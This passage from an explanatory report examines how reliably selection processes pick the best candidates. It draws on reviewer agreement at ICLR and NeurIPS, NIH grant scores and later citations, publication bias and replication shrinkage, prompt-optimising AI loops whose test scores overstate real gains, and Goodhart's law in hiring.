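| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.204 | 0.23 | 3.31 | 54% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.193 | 0.22 | 3.58 | 54% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | not given | 0.20 | 3.91 | 52% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.156 | 0.19 | 4.21 | 47% |

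The modelled correlations are a little higher than the recorded ones because the model allows for the coarseness of the rating scale. Both fell.

The correlation between two ratings of the same ICLR paper fell from 0.24 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2025 because papers' ratings differed less from one paper to another. The estimated variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The variance among one paper's ratings also fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, so more careless reviewing does not seem to explain the decline. If the variance between papers had stayed at its 2023 level, the correlation would have risen to 0.26. This explanation is based only on 2023 to 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, because ICLR changed the scale in 2026 and again in 2027.

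The ratings don't show why the papers' scores moved closer together. The share of ratings at 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, perhaps because more of the submissions were middling or because reviewers became reluctant to give high marks.

In either case, reliability depends on the candidates as well as the approver. Reviewers who can sort a varied pool may do much worse when the candidates are similar. Someone who uses experts to choose among very similar AI outputs should therefore measure reliability on those outputs, because an estimate from a more varied pool would be too high.

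Most of the modelled drop in 2027 comes from ICLR reducing its scale from six levels to four and from the average number of reviews per paper falling from 3.9 to 3.1. Arbuzov and colleagues simulate a conference that accepts 32% of papers, and measure what percentage of the accepted papers rank in the top 32% by the quality that reviewers share. This figure fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, and the rise in noise explains only 0.7 points of that fall.

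Huang found no robust trend in how often a second committee would reverse a decision at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, after allowing for withdrawn papers. But Huang used final scores, in which Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend. Reviewers give final scores after reading each other's reviews and the authors' replies, so those scores are no longer independent. First-round ratings are probably the better guide to noise, but they are not perfectly comparable across years, because the 2023 ratings come from the week in which ICLR released the reviews and the 2027 ratings from early in the discussion period.

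### Consistency is not correctness

Shared error inflates reliability, as in the worked example. If it is unrelated to quality, the correlation between committees is really

(quality + shared error) / (quality + shared error + noise)

where each term is a variance. No amount of repetition can separate quality from shared error. The 2.45 and the ICLR figures have the same limit, because "quality" in those models means whatever reviewers agree on.

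Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so would make the same wrong decisions.

In one version of their NeurIPS simulation, Arbuzov and colleagues let polished presentation sway every reviewer, giving it half the variance of quality. The process looked more reliable, because 56% of accepted papers got in again on a rerun, up from 50% without the bias. But papers ranking between the top 3% and the top 10% got in 66% of the time, down from 75% in the same runs without the bias. Nobody has measured how much presentation sways real reviewers, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

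The problem is worse when the approver is an AI, because two runs of one model share every bias the model learned in training. *APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for reviewing and revising papers, imitated the NeurIPS experiments with language models as the reviewers. The AI committees were more consistent than the human ones, and a given model's decisions hardly changed when it reviewed the papers again. But running an AI approver twice measures only the randomness in its answers, so a highly consistent approver can still have any amount of error that both runs share.

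Finding errors that reviewers share requires evidence from outside the review. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the submitted papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which lowers any correlation. Still, one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

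Cortes and Lawrence also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. They argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that no type of paper is rejected every time. Of the rejected papers they traced, 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals. If every committee had shared the same prejudice, those papers might not have been published.

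## Testing whether top scores predict results in grant funding

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so a funder also needs to know whether the proposals with the best scores produced the best research. Researchers test this by recording each proposal's score, waiting several years, and counting the project's papers, citations or patents. The largest studies of this kind use data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, which requires grantees to name their grant in every resulting paper. The main difficulty is that a rejected proposal usually leaves no project to follow up.

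### How much grant reviewers agree

Scores cannot predict much if they depend mostly on who reviewed the proposal. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, and the average of all the reviews of an application had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. The figures for machine-learning papers at NeurIPS are similar, at 0.29 and 0.55. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%, because reviewers mostly disagreed about particular applications.

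In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about quality, and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed in how they did it. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that NIH had funded all of the applications, some immediately and the rest after revision, so the sample contained no really poor proposals.

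After discussion, reviewers agree more with others on their own panel, but not with reviewers on other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports earlier results from the same group, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. This supports the suspicion that discussion is why NeurIPS reviewers agreed more with their own committee than with the other one.

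Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated how often chance decides who gets money. They used 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which had 45 panels of 7 to 13 members and averaged the members' scores. They resampled the scores to simulate what other reviewers might have decided. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports that 59% of the 620 funded grants sometimes lost in these simulations, and only 9% of all the proposals won every time. The 59% includes grants that rarely lost as well as grants that lost half the time, so it does not mean that another panel would have replaced 59% of the winners.

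Some studies report much better agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that expert reviewers of a large set of European Union research proposals gave very similar scores, even before discussing them. They suggest this may be partly because the proposals were generally good. If nearly every proposal deserves a high score, reviewers can give similar scores without being able to tell the proposals apart. For example, reviewers for the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, differed least in points but had the lowest reliability of the four, because their scores covered the narrowest range.

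### What scores predict among funded grants

*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer and colleagues, 2015) followed 6,873 new grants that NIH's heart, lung and blood institute funded between 1980 and 2011. It counted the articles from each grant that were among the 10% most cited of their topic, type and year. Grants with better scores produced somewhat more of these articles, but the area under the curve was only 0.52. This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful grant had a better score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Grants with better scores also received more money, and the number of top articles per million dollars was unrelated to the score.

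The evidence most favourable to peer-review scores comes from Li and Agha (2015; annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*). They studied 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH converts scores into percentiles, where 0 is best. Among funded grants from the same year and review committee, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) went with 19.6% fewer citations. The difference was still 14.8% after they adjusted for the applicant's publications, citations, career stage, earlier grants and institution, so most of what the scores predicted could not have been predicted from the applicant's record.

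Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Among these grants, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in productivity, and the area under the curve was 0.54. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

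Both results can be true, because one describes averages and the other describes individual grants. In the reanalysis, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, or 96 fewer over ten points. That is a third of the average of 291 citations per grant in the full data. But the standard deviation was 574 citations, so a difference of 96 is only a sixth of a standard deviation. A funder that makes thousands of grants would benefit from following the scores, but could predict very little about how any one grant would do.

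The two papers also agree that scores are most useful among the best-scored grants. Fang and colleagues found that grants with a percentile of 2 or better had significantly more citations than the rest, but that scores from 3 to 20 did not separate grants by citations. Li and Agha found that the relationship between score and output was steepest among the best-scored grants. Grants near the 0th percentile produced 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% by citations than grants near the 10th, about as many such papers as an average grant produces. The difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was only 0.0004.

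This is evidence that reviewers can recognise outstanding work, but part of the steepness comes from the percentile scale. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, the average proposal in the top 2% is 1.14 standard deviations above one at the 10th percentile, while the 20th and 30th percentiles are 0.32 apart. Reviewers who judged all proposals equally well would still appear more discerning at the top.

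Grant size may also explain some of the relationship between scores and results. Li and Agha's main comparisons do not adjust for it, and Lauer and colleagues found that grants with better scores had larger budgets. Citations also depend on the judgment of other scientists, who may share the reviewers' preferences for certain topics or styles, so a correlation between scores and citations may partly reflect shared error.

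### Grants from below the funding line

In 2009 the US government gave NIH $10.4 billion as part of an economic stimulus. NIH spent some of it on proposals that reviewers had rated as worthwhile but scored too low for the normal budget to cover. Researchers could then compare these projects with ones that had scored well enough to get regular funding.

*Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 of these stimulus grants with 458 regular ones at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The median citation impact per million dollars, adjusted for subject, article type and year, was 2.15 for the stimulus grants and 2.03 for the regular ones, a difference well within chance. The stimulus grants were smaller and shorter, with a median of $1.03 million over 3.0 years compared with $1.87 million over 4.9 years. The study therefore shows that the stimulus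 grants had about as much citation impact per dollar, but not that each project achieved as much.

*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) made the same comparison across all of NIH, which had funded more than 4,000 stimulus projects, and found that the regular projects did better. The stimulus projects had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce an article in the top 5% by citations, but they were no more likely to produce nothing. Attributes such as team size, recent grant money and the institution's record explained almost all of the difference, so the reviewers may have been relying on those.

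The larger study is the better guide to the average effect. Impact per million dollars varied so much among the 165 stimulus grants, with the middle half ranging from 0.73 to 4.68, that a sample of that size could easily miss a 14% difference. The line seems to separate better projects from worse ones on average, but not by much.

### Why following only the winners understates the scores

Researchers see results only for grant proposals that scored well, and those scores are close together. Among these proposals, scores may therefore have little to do with results, even if they would predict results well across all proposals. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Similarly, if a basketball coach picks only very tall players, height may have little to do with who scores the most points on the team, although it would matter a great deal if the coach had picked people at random.

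*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) argues that a correlation among funded grants is therefore not a valid test of whether scores predict results. Wang lists two further problems the paper raises. Grants awarded below the funding line are not a random sample of the proposals there, and funders often renegotiate a project after the review, so the results may not come from the project the reviewers scored. The first problem appears in the NIH data, where about 1% of the funded grants had percentiles worse than 50, and among these, worse scores were associated with more citations. Li and Agha infer that NIH staff had picked out a few promising proposals the reviewers had underrated.

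The size of the effect is easy to calculate if scores and results follow normal distributions. Let ρ be the correlation between scores and results among all proposals, and let u be the standard deviation of the funded proposals' scores divided by that of all the scores. Then

correlation among funded proposals = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

If the funder takes the best-scored 20%, u is 0.47. The table gives the correlation for two approvers. The first has a reliability of 0.55, as in the earlier worked example, and no shared error, so the scores correlate with true quality at √0.55, or 0.74. The second approver's scores correlate at 0.30 with the results that researchers can measure.

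| Proposals funded | Better approver | Weaker approver |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Best 50% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Best 20% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Best 10% | 0.41 | 0.13 |

Within each column, the approver's accuracy stays the same and only the choice of proposals to follow up changes. For the weaker approver, scores explain 9% of the variation in results among all proposals but only about 2% among the top-scoring 20%. The area under the curve for identifying the more successful half falls from 0.64 to about 0.56. Scores can therefore be moderately useful across all applications even if this area is just above 0.5 among funded grants.

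Among the grants that Fang and colleagues studied, the correlation between percentile and citations was about 0.09. If these were the best 20% of applications, using the same formula in reverse gives a correlation of about 0.19 among all applications. Studying only the top 20% would then have roughly halved the correlation, but even among all applications, scores would explain less than 4% of the variation in citations. This figure probably underestimates how well reviewers judge quality, because citations are a noisy measure of it and a few extremely successful grants dominate the raw counts.

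Range restriction also lowers agreement between reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues use it to explain the Foundation Dam's low reliability, and cite *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021), which warns about it. It could explain some of the disagreement among the NIH reviewers, who saw only proposals that NIH eventually funded. But a noisy panel funds proposals of quite varied quality. If a panel with a reliability of 0.55 funds the top 20%, the winners still have 57% of the original variance in quality. A single review with a reliability of 0.29 among all proposals would then have a reliability of about 0.19 among the winners, so range restriction alone would not bring it down to zero. With only 25 proposals, chance could account for much of the remaining gap between 0.19 and zero.

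### Accepted and rejected papers at NeurIPS 2014

The main difficulty with grants doesn't arise for conference papers, because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence could therefore count citations for both accepted and rejected papers. The correlation between review scores and citations was 0.22 for rejected papers and 0.05 for accepted ones.

Range restriction would make the correlation lower among accepted papers than among rejected ones, because the conference accepted about 25% of submissions and the top 25% of scores in a normal distribution are closer together than the other 75%. If the reviewers judged all papers equally well and the conference accepted strictly by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. Under these assumptions, range restriction explains about two-fifths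 of the fall from 0.22 among rejected papers to 0.05 among accepted papers.

The rest of the fall could mean that reviewers are worse at judging strong papers, but it is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could also be chance. It could also reflect where the papers appeared. The accepted papers were all at the same conference, while the rejected ones ended up anywhere from other leading conferences to personal web pages. If the better-scored rejected papers tended to reach more prominent outlets, the extra attention would have raised the correlation among the rejected papers. The chairs may also have accepted some low-scoring papers because they saw merits that the scores missed, as NIH staff seem to have done, and this would lower the correlation among the accepted papers.

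Among accepted papers, the main review score did not predict future citations, but two other reviewer ratings did to some extent. Reviewers' judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and later attracts citations. If so, confidence may predict popularity better than it predicts quality.

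### Removing weak candidates and ranking strong ones

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites a review suggesting that panels may be able to separate good proposals from flawed ones but have more difficulty distinguishing between proposals in the top tier. The NeurIPS results fit this description, as do Wang's results from 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Accepting the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have brought in more highly cited work than choosing rejected papers at random, so the scores could still separate better papers from worse ones below the acceptance threshold.

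Reviewers' disagreement about funding top proposals is weaker evidence for this pattern than it looks, because the funding line falls among the good proposals, where differences in score change more decisions. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, even though their scores were further apart on the poorer applications. Two reviewers who rate a proposal "fair" and "deficient" would both reject it, while two who rate it "excellent" and "good" may disagree about funding it.

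An approver can also seem better at removing weak candidates than at ranking strong ones while judging both equally well. In the normal model, the average result of the selected proposals is ρ times their average score, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The top 20% of scores average 1.40 and the top 10% average 1.75. Rejecting the bottom 80% therefore achieves four-fifths of the improvement from rejecting the bottom 90%, whatever the value of ρ. With the estimate of ρ = 0.19 for NIH, the average result rises by 0.26 standard deviations in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

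Scores can fail to rank a shortlist because the candidates are similar or because reviewers are worse at judging strong work. The cause makes little difference to someone who already has the shortlist. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could choose at random among the top 20%, but the few proposals at the very top did stand out in their own data, and random choice would give up that advantage. The cause matters more when the approver faces a much larger or more varied pool. If the problem is that the candidates are similar, the same approver can still pick out one that is far better than the rest. But if judgment gets worse as quality rises, a larger pool will help less than the normal model predicts.

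## Measuring how far selected results fall short in journals and AI self-improvement

Reviewers' scores and a grant's citations are on different scales, so the grant studies can show whether higher scores went with better results, but not how many points too high the winners scored. Journals and AI developers can measure that overstatement directly. They test the selected candidates again in the same way, on data that played no part in selecting them, and subtract:

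overstatement = score on the data used for selection − score on fresh data

The fresh data played no part in choosing the candidate, so errors in the second score average zero. The difference between the two scores is noisy for one winner, but the average over many winners can be precise. The method also needs no information about the losers, which were the main difficulty with grants. Like repeating a review, it cannot detect an error that affects both measurements.

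### The significance filter

Journals prefer to publish statistically significant results. By the usual convention, an estimated effect is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate's random error. If a treatment does nothing, its estimated effect passes this threshold 5% of the time.

Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, plotted more than a million published medical results by their distance from zero in standard errors and found strikingly few between −2 and 2. They also collected 732 results from preliminary analyses, which researchers had run before selecting anything for significance. Among these, results close to zero were the most common.

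Suppose a treatment has a true effect of one standard error. Studies of it will give significant results only 17% of the time. Even the smallest significant estimate is almost twice the true effect, and the average is 2.49 times the true effect. Van Zwet and Cator derive the general formula. For a true effect θ and a threshold c, both in standard errors, the average overstatement of a significant estimate's size is

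[φ(c − θ) + φ(c + θ) − 2θ(1 − Φ(c + θ))] / [2 − Φ(c − θ) − Φ(c + θ)]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area to the left of that point. The denominator is the study's power, the chance of a significant result. With θ = 1 and c = 1.96, the formula gives 0.254 / 0.170 = 1.49, the difference between 2.49 and the true effect of 1.

Quadrupling the number of participants halves the standard error, so the same treatment effect equals twice as many standard errors. The table shows how much difference this makes.

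| Study size | True effect in standard errors | Chance of significance | Average significant estimate as a multiple of the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the example | 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 |
| The example | 1 | 17% | 2.5 |
| Four times the example | 2 | 52% | 1.4 |
| Nine times the example | 3 | 85% | 1.1 |

In the smallest study, about 9% of the significant results have the wrong sign, so a helpful treatment appears harmful. In the example, the 95% confidence interval around a significant estimate contains the true effect only 84% of the time.

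A stricter threshold makes the overstatement worse. Some statisticians have proposed requiring a result so extreme that it would occur only 0.5% of the time if there were no effect, which means an estimate at least about 2.81 standard errors from zero. This would exclude 90% of the false positives that the usual threshold lets through. But in the example, only 3.5% of studies would pass, and their estimates would average 3.2 times the true effect.

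Small studies are common in medicine. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a significant result from a study with median power overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. By the formula above, that corresponds to a power of about 14%. Researchers can easily make the mistake of concluding that an effect must be strong if even a small study could detect it, which *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes as a known fallacy.

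These calculations assume that journals publish only significant results. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* notes that the real filter is less strict, because journals publish some non-significant findings.

### How much effects shrink in replications

A replication repeats a published study with new data. Researchers in the large replication projects write down their analysis plan in advance and report whatever they find, so the new estimate is not selected for its result.

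*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals, 97 of which had originally reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 of the replications should have been significant, but only 35 were. The average effect fell from a correlation of 0.403 to 0.197. The original effect was larger in 82 of the 99 studies that allowed a comparison, whereas without selection it would have been larger in about half.

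Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from two of the most selective journals, with about five times as many participants on average as the originals. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports on 26 more. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals.

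| Project | Studies or papers | Significant again, in the same direction | Replication effect as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 | 36% | 49% |
| Camerer and colleagues | 21 | 62% | about 50% |
| Online experiments | 26 | 54% | 45% |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 | 49% | 42% |

The last column compares average effects, except for Tyner and colleagues, who compare medians. The success rates vary, but in every project the effects shrank by half or slightly more.

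Low power cannot explain this, because Tyner and colleagues' replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size. Differences in time, place or participants between the original study and its replication could explain some of it. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 when the replicators collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 when they used existing datasets. One possible reason is that studies of existing datasets tend to be larger, and the filter inflates the results of large studies less.

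An average loss of half could mean that every effect is half as large as published, or that half the effects don't exist. Camerer and colleagues estimate that 67% of the original findings were true and that the true effects were 71% as large as published. If the false findings had no effect and the original effects were all about equally large, the average would fall to 0.67 × 0.71, or 48% of the original, close to what they observed. By this estimate, false findings account for 33 percentage points of the loss and exaggeration of real effects for another 19.

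The online experiments show a similar split. The 14 studies that replicated kept about 70% of their original effect, while the 12 that failed kept about 3%. Sorting the replications by significance is also a form of selection, so the effects look slightly too large in the first group and slightly too small in the second.

### Luck and questionable research practices

The significance filter overstates effects even if every research team runs one study, analyses it as planned and submits the result. Questionable research practices add a selection step before submission. For example, a researcher might try several analyses and report only the one that reached significance, which is a form of best-of-N selection where readers don't know N. If an effect does not exist, five independent analyses have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result, compared with 5% for a single analysis.

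The two causes correspond to different kinds of error. An honest researcher who gets a lucky result benefits from noise, while one who searches for a significant analysis exploits the journal's rule. Publishing every study regardless of its result would remove the filter, but researchers could still report the best of five analyses. Registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results, address both causes.

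The average correlation in the Open Science Collaboration's results fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could explain most of this decline. With the median original study's sample size, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.14. If every true correlation were 0.197, about 31% of such studies would have significant results, and those estimates would average about 0.34. If half the true correlations were zero and the other half were twice 0.197, the significant estimates would average about 0.36.

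But the calculation does not show that luck was the main cause, because questionable practices also produce inflated effects that shrink on replication. The strength of the original evidence does not distinguish luck from questionable practices either. Original results that would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time replicated in 63% of cases, compared with 18% for those that only just reached significance. A result could barely reach significance through luck, or because a researcher adjusted the analysis until it did. Tyner and colleagues list both explanations, along with weak quality control, but do not estimate how much each contributes.

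Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results to replicate, which would cause some shrinkage even if journals published everything. But when they examined all the relevant outcomes in a sample of 200 papers, 89.6% were already significant, so their choice excluded only about a tenth of the published results. Most of the selection probably took place before publication.

### AI systems that rewrite their own instructions

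An AI system that tests changes to itself and keeps whatever scores better applies a filter much like a journal's. The difference is that a developer can test the winner again within minutes. Hu and Tang did this with several Qwen models, a family of open-weight language models. Each run worked as follows:

- The model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."
- It sees the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
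- Each version is scored on the same small set of test items, and the best replaces the current instruction if it scores higher.
- The process repeats for 20 generations, with the same test items throughout.

Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items held out from selection. The main experiment used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

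| Model and task | Real gain, 16 test items | Final test score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Real gain, 256 test items | Final test score minus held-out accuracy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

When the test had 16 items, the final test score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. One lucky answer adds 6.25 points to a 16-item score but only 0.4 points to a 256-item score. The test score can therefore rise steadily without any real progress. On Banking77 with 16 items, it rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

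Few rewrites were real improvements. Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items in separate runs. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the instructions changed these figures little. In the main experiment with 16 items, 19 of the 69 changes that the system kept lowered held-out accuracy.

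Starting from a good instruction makes this problem easier to see, because the easy improvements have already been made. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, an instruction it had already improved in an earlier run. With 16 test items, its test scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by only −1.5 and 0.2 points, so nearly all the apparent progress was error.

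The same thing happened with GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions. With 16 test items, its selection scores implied a gain of 18.8 points on Banking77, but the real gain was 1.2. More test items made the scores more accurate but didn't clearly increase the real gain. For the same amount of testing, GEPA could try many more instructions with a small set, which may have made up for the noisier choices.

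### Predicting the overstatement of a kept change

Hu and Tang tested whether the normal model could predict how much test scores overstated the benefit of each change the system kept. They used separate pilot runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, and answers to individual test items to estimate the noise. They also accounted for the rule that a change must score higher than the current instruction, since a harmful rewrite is kept only if it gets a lucky score.

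For changes kept in the first generation with 16 items, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. It would have predicted 6.0 if it had ignored the acceptance rule. The close match is partly luck, because there were 21 such changes and the uncertainty was several points either way. The average also hides large errors on particular tasks. On Banking77 the formula predicted 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9, while for the smaller model on TREC it predicted 5.9 and the observed overstatement was 1.9. The formula is therefore a better guide to the average over many decisions than to any one application.

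After the system had kept one change, the test overrated further changes by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh test items. Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60%, but luck on the test items helped it win by raising its score to 70%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% will lose unless the test overrates it by more than 5 points. Reusing the items therefore makes it harder for new candidates to win, unless they benefit from the same luck.

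The smaller errors still add up. With 16 items, the current instruction's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points in the second half of the run, after subtracting the error in the starting instruction's score.

### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

If most changes are harmful and the test is noisy, demanding stronger evidence before keeping a change seems sensible. Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with simply keeping the best rewrite whenever it scored higher:

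- A calibrated rule combines the rewrite's score with pilot data on how good rewrites usually are, and keeps the rewrite only if its estimated true effect is positive.
- A confirmation rule picks the winner on half the test items and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half.
- A significance test keeps the winner only if its lead would be unlikely to arise by chance.

For single decisions on 16 fresh items, the calibrated rule beat keep-if-better by 0.77 points of held-out accuracy per decision, mainly because it kept a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it kept were still harmful, about the same share as under keep-if-better, so it was more cautious but no better at recognising improvements.

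Over whole runs with 16 items, this advantage disappeared. On average, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better, and the confirmation rule 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the calibrated rule runs from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better, so a benefit larger than that is unlikely. The significance test did much worse on TREC, where it scored 7.4 points lower with the smaller model and 12.3 lower with the larger one. With the smaller model, it kept only two changes in eight runs, while keep-if-better kept 22, so it missed most of the real improvements.

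Lock-in may explain why extra caution did not help, since reusing the test items already makes the keep-if-better rule harder to satisfy as a run goes on. A small experiment on TREC fits this explanation. When Hu and Tang drew new test items for every generation, the system kept twice as many changes, but its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. With only three runs of each kind, this is weak evidence that reusing a test can be better than replacing it.

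Fresh items were more clearly useful for measuring the final gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items not used in selection, which increased the amount of testing by about a tenth in a run with 16 selection items. Across 151 such runs, the gain measured on the selection items was too high by 10.8 points on average, while the gain measured on the fresh items was right on average. The typical error in a single run fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. Adjusting the scores with the normal model, without fresh items, also removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. Even an error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred fresh items.

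## Finding the errors that candidates can aim at, with evidence from hiring

Retesting the winning candidate on fresh data exposes a lucky score, because luck seldom repeats, but it does not expose an error that the candidate can cause at will. For example, an applicant who guesses that an employer wants tidy people can claim to be tidy on a second questionnaire as easily as on the first.

Exploitable errors can also occur in a small pool, because one of even ten candidates can know how to produce them. Luck alone seldom produces a large error in a pool that small. At the reliability of 0.55 in the earlier worked example, a candidate has about a 1 in 700 chance of scoring two standard deviations too high by luck, so an approver would have to consider 10,000 candidates to meet about 14 such errors.

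Hiring is a good place to look for such errors. Bangerter, Roulin and König (2012) point out in *Personnel Selection as a Signaling Game* that applicants and employers have an incentive to give accurate information only when it is to their advantage.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which selecting on a measure can break its connection with the goal. Each can happen in hiring:

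- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects its noise. The applicant with the best interview rating is probably good, but probably also met the interviewer on a generous day.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Applicants who have worked for several firms may know more than those who have worked for one, but an applicant with thirty previous employers probably cannot keep a job.
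- Causal: the approver's own action changes the measure without changing the goal. An employer notices that people who took a certain evening course work harder, because diligent people sign up for it. If the employer then pays every applicant to take the course, having taken it no longer indicates diligence.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals acts on the measure. Applicants who want the job give whatever answers they think will get it.

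The regressional case is the winner's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to beat, because an approver can use statistics to discount high scores. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it isn't an example of Goodhart's law. The objection has some force, since the top-scoring candidate is still the best choice in the normal model. Extremal failures, which include the unequal and heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier, are harder to anticipate because the approver's experience comes from ordinary candidates.

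Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial case further. In one version, which they call the cobra effect, the approver creates the problem by offering a reward. The name comes from a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. The reward gives the other person a reason to raise the approver's measure, in addition to whatever they already wanted. They then look for something that affects the measure but stayed constant when the approver first checked that the measure worked. In personality tests, that can be exaggeration, which hardly varies when an employer checks the test on current staff, who gain nothing by exaggerating, but does vary once a job depends on the answers.

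### Who reaches the top of a personality test

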